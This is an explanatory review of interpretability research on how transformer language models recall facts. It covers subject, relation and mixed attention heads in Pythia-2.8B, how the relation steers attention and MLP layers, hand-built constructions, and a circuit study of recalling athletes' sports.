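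The probes from Pythia-2.8B favor translation over storage. A head that gives the country of the Colosseum, Roger Federer and the Taj Mahal would need a separate association for each of them if it stored the facts, but only one per country if it translated. Promoting "Swedish" for Niels Bohr is an error that would be expected from a head that reads a rough Scandinavian component, but this is not conclusive, because a head that stores facts could make the same error if Bohr's vector is similar to a Swede's.

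Depending on the fact, heads may well either store the link between entity and attribute or translate an attribute that earlier layers have already added. Storage seems most plausible for pairs of common words, such as countries and capitals, where the head's weights alone reproduce the link. For less common subjects with names of several tokens, earlier layers have to combine the tokens anyway and can add the attribute at the same time, so the head only has to translate it.

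## Does the model look up one answer or add up several partial ones?

When the last token attends to "Colosseum", one head may write "Italy", another "Rome" and a third something else about the building. If the requested attribute is the country, the model still has to arrive at "Italy". In Geva and colleagues' account, the model looks up the answer, using the relation to select the one attribute that the heads extract. Chughtai and colleagues argue that the model mostly adds up several partial answers, each of which also favours wrong words. Their evidence comes mainly from Pythia-2.8B.

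### Two overlapping sets of words

Let S be the set of the subject's attributes under any relation, and R the set of possible answers to the given relation for any subject. For the Colosseum, S includes Italy, Rome and ruins. For "is in the country of", R includes Italy, Spain and every other country. The right answer is in both sets.

Suppose some components raise the logits of words in S while others raise the logits of words in R. In this invented example, the softmax runs over only three words:

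| | Italy | Rome | Spain | Probability of "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject part | 2 | 2 | 0 | 47% |
| Relation part | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 74% |

Each part alone leaves Italy tied with another word, but their sum puts Italy clearly ahead. Because the softmax uses exponentials, adding logits multiplies odds. The subject part makes Italy e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as Spain, and the relation part makes it e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as likely as Rome. Replacing the relation part with a second copy of the subject part would help much less, because Italy and Rome would both have logits of 4 and Italy's probability would still be just below 50%.

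The logits of any transformer are a sum, apart from the final normalisation, so the claim needs a narrower definition. Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if it meets three conditions:

- Several components each directly raise the right answer's logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary.
- These components favour clearly different sets of words.
- Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if some components have another word on top.

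They illustrate this with a model that has to recognise multiples of 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score of every even number, another adds 1 for every multiple of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit tests for them.

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that training might favour this arrangement because adding several simple circuits takes fewer sequential steps than finding the one right attribute. They also suggest that raising the scores of some wrong answers does little harm, because the softmax makes those answers improbable once the right one has a large enough lead.

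### Splitting a head's effect by source token

To find out which words of the prompt a head's contribution comes from, Chughtai and colleagues split its direct logit attribution by source position and add up the shares within each part of the prompt:

effect on the attribute's logit = D_subject + D_relation + D_prefix

For "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", D_subject adds up the terms for "The Colosseum", D_relation those for "is in the country of", and D_prefix those for "Fact:". Chughtai and colleagues average the first two over all prompts with the same relation and classify each head by their ratio:

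- Subject head: D_subject / D_relation > 10
- Relation head: D_relation / D_subject > 10
- Mixed head: any ratio in between

A head's type depends on the relation. The definition doesn't use attention weights, but they match it well. Subject heads attend mostly to the subject, relation heads mostly to the relation, and mixed heads to both.

The threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge, and it makes the mixed group very broad. A head that draws 90% of its effect from the subject has a ratio of 9, so it counts as mixed. Head 8 in layer 26, which they class as mixed, behaves like a subject head on one prompt, where it adds about 1.8 to the logit of "France" from the words "The Eiffel Tower" and less than 0.1 from the relation.

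The method also captures components that raise the logits of all countries equally. Researchers often measure how much a component changes the difference between two logits, such as those of "Italy" and "France". These components don't affect that difference, even though the model needs them to rank countries above other words. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Comparing the logits of "Mary" and "John" can explain how the model ranks one name above the other, but not why it outputs a name at all.

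### What the heads and MLP layers write

Head 17 in layer 22 is a subject head for sports. When it reads the name of a basketball player, it writes "basketball" and "NBA". Its attention to Michael Jordan stays high whatever the prompt asks about him. Even when the prompt asks for his country, a subject head still adds substantially to the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. It does little harm as long as the other components favour countries, since "basketball" then gets no support from them. (A few subject heads do attend more strongly when the relation suits them, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries.)

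Relation heads write many possible answers without singling out the right one. Head 31 in layer 13 is a relation head for both sports and countries. On a broader set of 10,000 prompts, its strongest words were ones such as "locations", "places" and "cities". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that it also responds to sports because a sport's name can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium". In the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the most important relation head mainly promotes words for things one can play or perform. It ranks "soccer", "tennis", "football", "ballet" and "violin" above "basketball", which comes 31st.

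If relation heads ignore the subject, their outputs should be interchangeable between subjects. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. For sports, the patches did not hurt the right answer on average. For countries, they did not lower its log-probability on average, but they slightly reduced its lead over the other subject's country, so the country heads may carry a little information about the subject. These averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, and the patches generally helped prompts where the right answer had a low probability.

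Head 22 in layer 23 is a mixed head that writes countries. Its contributions to the right answer's logit were:

| Subject and attribute | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum: Italy | 0.96 | 0.30 | 1.26 |
| The Eiffel Tower: France | 1.18 | 0.42 | 1.59 |
| The Taj Mahal: India | 0.86 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

The sum of the two shares differs slightly from the total because the head also reads the prefix. For the Colosseum, the same head adds 0.94 to "Rome", so much of the choice between Italy and Rome depends on other components.

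The MLP layers at the last token form the fourth mechanism. Their summed output raises the scores of many words in R without giving the correct one a larger boost, and the pattern varies little with the subject. When the model has to name the Eiffel Tower's country, the words these layers boost most include "Niger", "Georgia", "Zimbabwe" and "Burk", the beginning of Burkina Faso. "France" is not in the top 50.

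Such a boost could explain some of the MLP results of Merullo and colleagues, who saw an MLP layer replace "Poland" with "Warsaw" at the last token. Suppose attention has given Poland a score of 5, Warsaw 3 and Paris 0, and the MLP layer adds 3 to every capital. Warsaw then leads with 6, even though the layer did not favor it over other capitals. This works only if attention has already raised Warsaw above the other capitals. Lv and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that does something similar, writing the right capital among its top words.

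But MLP layers do more than provide uniform boosts. Yan and Jia found that MLP outputs in two newer models favoured the answers more when the last token could attend to the subject. In Pythia-2.8B, MLP layers also had a substantial indirect effect that depended on the subject for some relations. Chughtai and colleagues do not explain this effect.

### How much each mechanism matters

Chughtai and colleagues attribute 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers. They left out several components that lower the logit, so these are shares of the remaining contributions.

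They also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits. Later components still received their normal input, so they could not compensate for the loss. The table shows the resulting increase in loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, for four of the eight relations they report:

| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
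|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For countries, the normal loss of 0.51 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 60%. Without the relation heads' direct contribution, that probability falls below 2%.

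Every removal raises the loss, as the additive account predicts, but two of the increases are small. Removing subject heads barely raises the loss for sports, probably because mixed heads also read the athlete's name. Of the ten heads with the largest effects on the sports prompts, seven are mixed and only two are subject heads. Removing relation heads barely raises the loss for macronutrients. Some facts therefore depend on all four mechanisms, while others need fewer.

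The words near the top of the model's final ranking give some further support. In the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. This is weak evidence, because a model that looked up the country could also give some probability to other countries, and a component that wrote only "Italy" might also raise the related word "Rome". An unrelated word from S is more informative. When the prompt asks where Stephen Hawking is a professor, "CBE", a British honour, ranks 31st out of about 50,000 words in the vocabulary. That is easier to explain if some head writes facts about Hawking that the prompt does not ask for.

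### Subject information in the relation's words

The attribution method identifies the position a head reads from, which may differ from where the information originated. In all these prompts the subject comes first, so the word "country" can attend to "Colosseum" and take up information about it. The mixed head in layer 23 seems to use such information, because it writes "Italy" most strongly from the relation's tokens in the Colosseum prompt, even though "is in the country of" alone doesn't favor Italy over Spain.

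To measure this leakage, Chughtai and colleagues blocked all but the last of the relation's tokens from attending to the subject. "Italy" then dropped from first to 16th place among the words that this head wrote from the relation, but "France" and "India" stayed first for the other two landmarks. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer's rank worsened in eleven, stayed the same in four and improved in three. The block may not have stopped all the leakage, because the relation's last token could still attend to the subject.

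Information cannot pass from the relation tokens back to the subject tokens, so the relation affects D_subject only through the attention weights. But D_relation may include a good deal of information about the subject, so a large D_relation is weaker evidence of a separate relation mechanism than a large D_subject is of a subject mechanism.

The problem seems greater in Pythia-6.9B. Its most important relation head for sports, head 6 in layer 26, writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head wrote the same set of sports for every athlete. They conclude that an earlier head copies the athlete's sport to the word "sport", where head 6 reads it along with other sports. The contributions still add up, but they are no longer independent.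 Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits, but two sizes of one model family aren't enough to establish a trend.

### A small and selective set of facts

Chughtai and colleagues wrote their dataset by hand. It has 106 prompts covering ten relations, one of which, "is in the country of", has only seven subjects. They used GPT-4 to generate candidates for S and R, then filtered them manually. The sets are incomplete. For example, R for countries lacks Burkina Faso.

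In this analysis, an answer counts as correct if it is among the model's ten highest-scoring words. The correct answer usually ranks first, but the analysis can include prompts where the model would output something else. Some prompts also have a doubtful premise. The subjects for "is a professor at the university of" include Charles Darwin, who was never a professor. A model has no professorship of his to look up, so it may have to combine what it associates with Darwin and with universities.

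The selection favours relations whose answers form a clear category, such as sports, countries or cities. For these, a component can easily raise all of R. Relations like "is famous for" have no such category, and addition may work less well for them. Chughtai and colleagues say their account also holds for less common categories of words, though individual components often have weaker effects there.

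### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The clearest later support for a separate relation contribution comes from individual neurons in the MLP layers. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. Switching off more of a relation's neurons makes the model fail on more of that relation's facts, and can improve its answers for other relations. The improvement would make sense if these neurons, like subject heads, sometimes raise answers to a relation that the prompt does not ask about.

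*Back Attention* (2025) also finds that models extract attributes at two positions, the entity and the relation. For simple prompts of the form "[entity]'s [relation] is", it describes an enrichment stage and an extraction stage at each position. When a question requires two facts in sequence, errors often arise during extraction at the relation, where conflicting logits disrupt the right answer. Adding up partial answers can fail in this way if the contributions to a wrong answer become too large.

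*Failure by Interference* (2025) applies the additive account to errors in balancing parentheses, attributing them to faulty components that outweigh sound ones. Multiplying the outputs of the more reliable components by a fixed factor made the models substantially more accurate at both this task and arithmetic. According to the paper, an additive account may miss mechanisms that suppress noise. The same concern applies to the shares for Pythia-2.8B, which exclude components that lower the correct answer's logit.

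None of these three results tests whether the effects of two contributions add up. Direct logit attribution can't test this either, because its shares add up by construction. Niwa and colleagues tested it by intervention. They let information from a year such as "2010" flow to the subject's tokens, to the last token, or through both routes at once, and compared how much the right answer's margin over a competing answer grew. If the effects add up, and one route alone raises this margin by 2 and the other by 1, opening both should raise it by 3.

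In the Llama, Qwen and Ministral models, the separate gains added up to within 5% of the joint gain. In the DeepSeek model, their sum was 7% below it. Both routes helped on their own in 73% to 82% of the prompts where at least one did. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's full effect, so some of the effect depended on other positions.

This is good evidence that a model can add two partial signals, but both signals carry information about the year, so it does not show that information about the subject and the relation combines in the same way. The route straight to the last token also depends on the MLP layers there. When Niwa and colleagues added the year's signal at the last token, it restored 37% to 49% of the difference in margin between the two years through the MLP layers, and at most 1% without them. The effects of the two routes add up almost exactly, but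 the signal that attention brings from the year favours the right answer only after the MLP layers transform it.

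## How does the relation influence what the heads read?

Geva and colleagues propose that the model looks up a single attribute. This requires the relation at the last token to control which heads read the subject. A country head should attend strongly to "Colosseum" when the prompt is about its country and weakly otherwise. The relation doesn't control some heads, such as the subject heads that write "basketball" for Michael Jordan regardless of the relation in the prompt. The QK circuit sets each head's attention weights, so how much control the relation has in general depends on this circuit.

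### What a query from the relation requires

The last token's vector x_N supplies the query, and the vector x_s at the subject's last token supplies a key. Suppose x_N is the sum of a part r that carries the relation and a part o that carries everything else. Leaving normalisation aside, the head's raw score for the subject is

score(s) = (r W_Q) · (x_s W_K) / √d + (o W_Q) · (x_s W_K) / √d

The relation queries the subject if the first term is large for some relations and small for others. This requires that r reach the last token before the head's layer, that W_Q carry it into the query, and that it match something in the subject's key, such as a component shared by everything that has a country. The head must also write the kind of attribute the relation specifies, or the extra attention will bring in the wrong attribute.

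The attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Replacing "country" with "sport" changes the query, but it changes the key at that word too. If the head attends strongly to "sport", its weight on the subject falls even if the query stays the same. A cleaner measure is the ratio of the head's weight on the subject to its weight on the first token, which equals e raised to the difference between their scores. Both positions come before the relation, so their keys are the same in the two prompts and only a different query can change the ratio. (In models that encode relative position inside attention, the prompts must also have the same length.)

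### Selection by degrees

In an invented example, a country head divides its attention between the subject and the first token. Attention to the first token has little effect because the head writes almost nothing from it. With a weight of 1 on the subject, the head would add 3 to the logit of "Italy".

| The prompt asks for | Subject's score | First token's score | Weight on the subject | Added to "Italy" |
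|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 2.64 |
| Sport | 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The relation makes a large difference here, but the head still adds 0.81 to the logit of "Italy", which more than doubles its odds against a word the head does not affect. The subject's score would have to fall to about −2.6 to bring the weight down to 0.01.

The softmax can also hide the relation's influence. If the subject scored 10 for the country and 7 for the sport, the same drop of 3 would lower the weight only from 0.9997 to 0.993. A head with nearly constant attention may therefore still have a query that depends on the relation.

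Attention scales a head's whole output from a position, so if the head writes both "Italy" and "Rome" when it reads "Colosseum", attention cannot select one over the other.

### Three ways for the relation to act

The relation can affect the answer by changing the attention weights, but it can also raise the logits of all countries directly, through heads that read the relation's words or through MLP layers. Or it can act after extraction. In that case, the heads bring several attributes, or just the subject, to the last token, and the relation influences which attribute the MLP layer there produces from them.

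A trained model could use all three at once. Each can change the answer from "Italy" to "Rome" when the prompt asks for the city, so the answer alone is not enough to tell which one caused the change.

### How attention changes when only the relation changes

Chughtai and colleagues measured this influence most directly. They kept Michael Jordan as the subject, varied the relation and compared the attention of several subject heads in Pythia-2.8B. Unlike the basketball head, head 2 in layer 17, which writes countries and related words, attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city. Other heads varied in ways the researchers mostly could not interpret.

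Such clear cases of the relation acting through the query were rare, and even in this one the relation only partly selects the answer. The head attends more when the prompt asks for either a country or a city, and for the Colosseum it writes both "Italy" and "Rome", so the extra attention cannot determine which of the two is the answer. The comparison also uses attention weights rather than raw scores, so it could miss the relation's influence on heads whose weight is already close to 1.

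The basketball head also attends less to athletes who play other sports, because their keys differ from those of basketball players. It attends strongly to a subject that has the kind of attribute the head writes, whether or not the prompt is about that attribute.

*InversionView* (2024) supports the view that heads often ignore the relation. The method interprets an activation by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same activation. In one example, a head's output encoded exactly the requested attribute, but the closest matching input contained a different relation, so the match with the request was a coincidence. The 25 heads in the analysis tended to move the subject's main attribute, whatever the prompt asked for. Different heads sometimes moved different attributes of the same subject, but there was no other obvious pattern in which heads moved which kinds of attribute.

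The paper offers another explanation for the extraction events that Geva and colleagues counted in the combined output of each layer's heads. Some heads write facts about the subject and others write answers of the right type, so the requested attribute could rank first in the sum even if no head selected it.

### Attention also depends on whether the model knows the subject

Attention to the subject also varies when the relation stays the same. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies two heads in Gemma 2 2B (head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20) that extract attributes for several types of entity. Both attend more to entities the model can recall facts about than to entities it can't.

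To test what causes this, the researchers added a direction associated with unknown entities to the vector at the entity's last token. Attention to the entity fell, even for entities the model knew. Adding the direction for known entities increased attention. The intervention changes the entity's key directly, but the prompt's last token may also pick up some of the change in earlier layers and form a different query.

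*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a later study of the Polish language model family Bielik, suggests that the effect extends well beyond a few heads. It ranks heads by how well the spread of their attention separates known from fabricated entities. In each model, only one or two heads were among the best 20 in all four subject areas. The average rank correlation between areas was 0.27 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.56 in the 11-billion-parameter model. These results are correlational, and the paper notes that they are compatible with a small causal circuit whose effects spread to later heads.

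### Explaining attention scores by features

Newer methods try to explain why a head gives a position a high score. They break the vectors into features, which are directions that stand for something recognisable, such as "opposite" or "adjective". Many of them find the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each vector using only a few active features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the resulting score as

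score = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j s_ij + bias terms

Here z_i is the strength of feature i at the last token, z_j is the strength of feature j at the position the head reads, and s_ij is a fixed number that depends on the head's weights. If the relation queries the subject, some relation feature i and subject feature j should have a large s_ij. Some bias terms depend only on the features at the position being read. A head in which these terms dominate will attend to suitable subjects whatever relation the prompt expresses.

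*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies this kind of decomposition to Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its closest example to a relation query is a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), which the model completes with "grand" (big). Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

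This is good causal evidence that a requested relation can act through the query, but antonyms are not facts about named entities. The relation also comes before "petit" in this prompt, so the vector at "petit" may already reflect it. That cannot happen at "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in the country of", where the relation comes later.

Heads can also combine a constant tendency with one that depends on the context. Studying a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found heads with a general bias towards attending to correct answers, which was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The country head in Pythia could work similarly, always attending somewhat to the subject and attending more when the relation fits.

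The QK circuit can contain associations between a subject and its attributes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads matched colour features on the query side with banana features on the key side. Replacing those "yellow" features with "red" ones changed where the heads attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". However, these heads check an attribute already in the prompt rather than retrieve a missing one.

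A head that links countries with cities doesn't necessarily retrieve facts either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) studied a head in the same model using 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average from each. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and was close to zero for other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's projections, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17. So W_Q and W_K reverse the association, and the head attends to cities that do not belong to the country. Its behaviour on ordinary text was less clear, and Luger and colleagues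 think they have explained only part of what it does with places.

Other methods look for a smaller set of relevant directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes conditions under which only a few singular directions of the QK matrix account for a high score, so the head relies on only a few dimensions of each token's vector. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such features without training an autoencoder or a probe. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules, in which one feature followed later by another makes some output more or less likely. A rule for factual recall might make "Italy" more likely when an Italian landmark is followed by a request for a country. These methods could test whether heads have such rules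 for ordinary factual relations.

Explaining a score does not fully explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at other positions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Luger and colleagues likewise leave open how often heads use the softmax to attend to one thing if it is present and to another if not. The country head in the invented example uses the softmax this way when it falls back on the first token.

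### Evidence for direct boosts and for steering MLP layers

In pretrained models, the strongest evidence is for direct boosts, and it comes from the relation heads and MLP layers that Chughtai and colleagues studied in Pythia-2.8B. When attention only partly selects the right attribute, a direct boost can finish the selection. For example, if a head writes both "Italy" and "Rome", the boost can put "Italy" ahead.

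The clearest evidence that the relation can steer an MLP layer comes from small models trained on invented facts. The main experiments in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* use a one-layer transformer, 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. Attention gives every position equal weight, so the relation cannot change what the model reads, and the model has to select the requested attribute after attention.

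The researchers altered the part of a subject's representation that encoded its attribute for one relation. The model's answer for that relation changed accordingly, while its answers for other relations mostly stayed the same. They also froze the MLP layer, invented new facts and calculated subject vectors that encoded them. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining, so the MLP layer had learned to select an attribute by relation rather than to store individual facts.

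When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, the selection often failed. With 48 dimensions and 16 relations, the model was right 59% of the time. In 84% of its errors, it gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

In pretrained models the evidence is less direct. Merullo and colleagues found an MLP output that could turn a country into its capital, and Yan and Jia found MLP layers that favoured the right answers more when the last token could read the subject. Neither experiment changed the relation information entering the MLP layer while keeping what the heads had extracted the same. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that MLP layers use either the output of relation heads or the relation information itself, but they did not test this.

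### What theoretical constructions prove

Researchers have also chosen weights by hand to prove that a transformer can select attributes in particular ways. This shows that such mechanisms are possible, but not that training produces them.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, where a subject's vector holds one block of numbers per relation, the construction with a separate head for each relation makes its selection through the query. Each relation j has a code u_j, a list of d_u numbers that are each +1 or −1. When the prompt names relation j, the head for relation i forms the query

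q = 2 (u_i · u_j) − (7/4) d_u

If i and j are the same relation, the dot product is d_u and q is d_u/4. For different relations, the codes are far enough apart that q is at most −d_u/4. The subject has a positive key and the relation token has an equally large negative one, so the head attends to the subject when q is positive and copies its block from there. When q is negative, the head attends to the relation token, where that block is empty. With large enough keys, almost all the attention goes to one of the two tokens, unlike the partial selection in the invented example.

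A second construction needs only two heads per layer, but 1 + log₂ R layers for R relations. The first layer copies all the subject's attributes to the relation token. Each later layer uses one digit of the relation's binary code and deletes the attributes whose code has the other digit in that position. One head deletes them while the other attends to the opening token, which contributes nothing. With 16 relations, five layers are enough, and the number of remaining attributes falls from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1. In this design, the relation doesn't influence what the model first reads from the subject, only which of the extracted attributes remain.

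An MLP layer can also make the selection in a single step. Let v be an entry of an attribute's block, either +1 or −1, and let p be a penalty that is 0 for the requested relation and at least 2 for every other. The MLP computes

output = ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If p is 0, the output is v. If p is 2 or more, both terms are 0 and the entry disappears.

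Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a model can also find the answer without the relation querying the subject. Their relation head adds 1 to every attribute of the requested type. Their subject head always attends to the subject and subtracts 1 from every attribute that does not belong to it. For the Colosseum's country, this gives:

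| Word | Relation head | Subject head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Among these words, subtracting 1 from every word that does not fit the Colosseum has the same effect as adding 1 to every word that does. The construction is therefore close to the additive account of Pythia-2.8B, even though the construction's subject head works by suppression.

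Vasudeva and colleagues also trained a one-layer, attention-only model with three heads on invented facts. One head came to attend to the subject and another to the relation, and their outputs closely matched the construction. But this architecture rules out a query that depends on the relation, which a deeper model could learn. The prompt ends in a separator token, and with only one layer, the query at that token is computed before any information about the relation can reach it.

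Training may also favour direct boosts at first. Nichani and colleagues prove that in a simplified transformer, the weights for relations grow before those for subjects, until the model predicts roughly as well as it can from the relation alone.

Researchers could test how much the relation affects a pretrained model's answer through attention weights by copying the weights from one prompt to another. They could record every head's attention weights at the last token of "The Colosseum is in the city of" and impose them on "The Colosseum is in the country of". If the answer changes from "Italy" to "Rome", the weights are enough to determine which attribute the model gives. If it stays "Italy", the relation must be able to select the country in another way, through the content of its own words or through the MLP layers.

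## How does a small model recall which sport an athlete plays?

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to follow one kind of fact through a whole model. It traces how Pythia-2.8B, the model in which Chughtai and colleagues studied subject and relation heads, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The researchers mainly wanted to know how MLP layers turn a person's name into knowledge about that person. To isolate this step, they first had to find where the sport becomes available and how it gets to the last token. They explained fairly well how the sport reaches the last token, but not how the MLP layers produce it.

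Each prompt began with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about another athlete with the sport left out. Without the example, the model gave considerable probability to continuations such as "his" and "her". The example probably raises the logits of all sports, as relation heads do. The team chose golf because none of the tested athletes plays it, so the example should not favour any of the possible answers.

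The Google DeepMind team used Pythia-2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task for a large number of athletes. They took several thousand athletes from Wikidata who played baseball, basketball or American football, and kept about 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

### Why a name needs a combined lookup

Individual tokens in a name usually carry little information about the person. "Adam Smith" shares a token with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith", but the three have little else in common. A few surnames are linked to a sport, perhaps because one famous athlete has that name. Google DeepMind's researchers trained a probe on the summed token vectors of two-token names, and it identified the sport correctly for about 50% of athletes it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing. The model is far more accurate, so most of its knowledge must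 depend on the combination of tokens.

Adding up what each token suggests can't provide this. Suppose the score for basketball is the sum of one number for the first name and one for the surname. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If the two real players each score 2, the two invented names must have a total of 4, so at least one of them scores 2 or more. To recognise Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also recognising Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, the model has to do something nonlinear, such as checking that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together.

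### From separate tokens to a readable sport

Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the athlete's name at the name's last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined tokens into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport. Heads in the middle and later layers carry the sport to the last token of the prompt. This largely agrees with the three-stage account of Geva and colleagues, but adds that the model assembles the name before looking up facts about the athlete.

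For names of two tokens, the result of the assembly is close to a plain sum:

vector at the surname ≈ f(first name) + g(surname) + b

Here g is the surname's initial vector plus the output of MLP layer 0. In Pythia, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives only the token itself and works like a second table of token vectors. f is what the heads in layers 0 and 1 carry over from the first name, and b is a constant from the start of the text. Because the outputs of f and g point in different directions, the model can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

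The lookup hardly depends on the words before the name. When Nanda and colleagues gave the model only an athlete's name, the sport was nearly as easy to read at the name's last token as in the full prompt. Early layers do use some wider context in general, though. When the team kept only the most recent few tokens of ordinary text and compared the resulting vectors with the originals, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, even at layer 0.

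### How path patching found the heads

Unlike ordinary patching, path patching replaces a component's output along only one chosen connection and leaves the rest of the run unchanged. Take one prompt about Tim Duncan, who played basketball, and another about George Brett, who played baseball. To measure a head's direct effect at the last token, the researchers pass its output from the Brett prompt to the unembedding, while all other components still receive its output from the Duncan prompt. They then compute

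direct effect = (basketball logit − baseball logit) before patching − the same difference after patching

The difference shrinks if the head was writing Duncan's sport. Only a small set of heads and MLP layers had much effect. The measure leaves out anything that later components do with a head's output, so the important heads must already write in directions that favour the right sport over the wrong one. The six heads with the strongest effects attended mostly to the last token of the name. Otherwise, they mostly attended to the start of the text or to the line break, where heads tend to attend when no other token is relevant to them.

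Some of these heads specialise. Head 24 in layer 19 mattered consistently only for baseball players. Head 17 in layer 22, the subject head that writes "basketball", mattered for basketball players and some baseball players. It can matter for a baseball player because patching in its output from a basketball player's prompt raises the score for basketball, the wrong sport.

The measure compares two sports, so it misses components that raise the scores of all sports equally. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier work for the same omission.

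### One head with two roles

The researchers then traced what the six heads read at the name. They replaced one component's output at the name's last token, but only along the path through a given head's OV circuit to the logits. For the head with the largest direct effect, head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20), the signal came mainly from earlier MLP layers at that position. For the other five, including the second most important, head 9 in layer 21, a large part of the signal came from L16H20.

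L16H20 thus affects the answer from two positions. At the last token of the prompt, it reads the name and writes the sport, which directly raises that sport's logit. At the last token of the name, it usually attends to that same token and writes the sport back into its vector, where heads in later layers pick it up. With s for the name's last token and N for the prompt's last token, the two outputs are approximately

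at the last token: A_Ns · x_s W_VO

at the name: A_ss · x_s W_VO

These vectors differ only in strength. So when head 9 in layer 21 reads the name, the sport is already there in the same form that L16H20 writes to the output. L16H20 moves the sport directly to the last token, and it also writes the sport at the name, from which a later head copies it to the last token.

The step at the name can't depend on the relation in that sentence, because "plays the sport of" comes later, though the earlier golf example could influence it somewhat. This mechanism can extract an attribute before the model processes the relation, which fits with the finding that sports heads in this model still write a sport when the prompt is about an athlete's country.

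It also makes enrichment and extraction harder to separate. An attention head helps prepare the subject's vector, and some of the later heads that appear to extract the sport are partly passing on what that head has already extracted. Direct logit attribution would attribute the layer-21 head's contribution to "basketball" entirely to that head, even though much of the content came from layer 16. The evidence suggests that these later heads copy or translate the fact rather than store it in their own weights.

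### How much of the model the task needs

If L16H20 does most of the extraction, its weights should be enough to read the sport. The Google DeepMind team replaced everything from layer 16 onward with three scores, computed from the vector at the name's last token:

scores = (x_s − average x_s) W_VO W_U[baseball, basketball, football]

Like the head probes of Chughtai and colleagues, this one needs no training, so it can't overfit to the athletes. The team then removed more of the model:

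| What remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% |
| Full prompt, with the L16H20 probe in place of the later computation | 98% |
| Name only, no attention outputs from layer 2 onward, MLP layers up to 15 | 94% |
| The same, with MLP layers only up to 6 | 85% |

The 100% follows from how the athletes were selected, since an answer with more than half of the probability always ranks first. The drop to 98% is partly because the model can recognize some athletes before the end of their names. For example, the first four tokens of a five-token name may already identify the person, and L16H20 then sometimes attends to an earlier token than the one the probe reads.

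Removing attention from layer 2 onward did little damage to the lookup, but removing it in layer 0 or layer 1 destroyed it. So attention has to combine the tokens of the name first, and MLP layers can then do nearly all the rest at a single position. Layer 6 was chosen as the end of the lookup for convenience. With the rest of the model intact, the probe reaches about 90% at layer 6 and levels off around layer 8. Head L16H20 still relies heavily on MLP layers 8, 11 and 13, which the researchers think amplify the sport signal instead of looking it up again.

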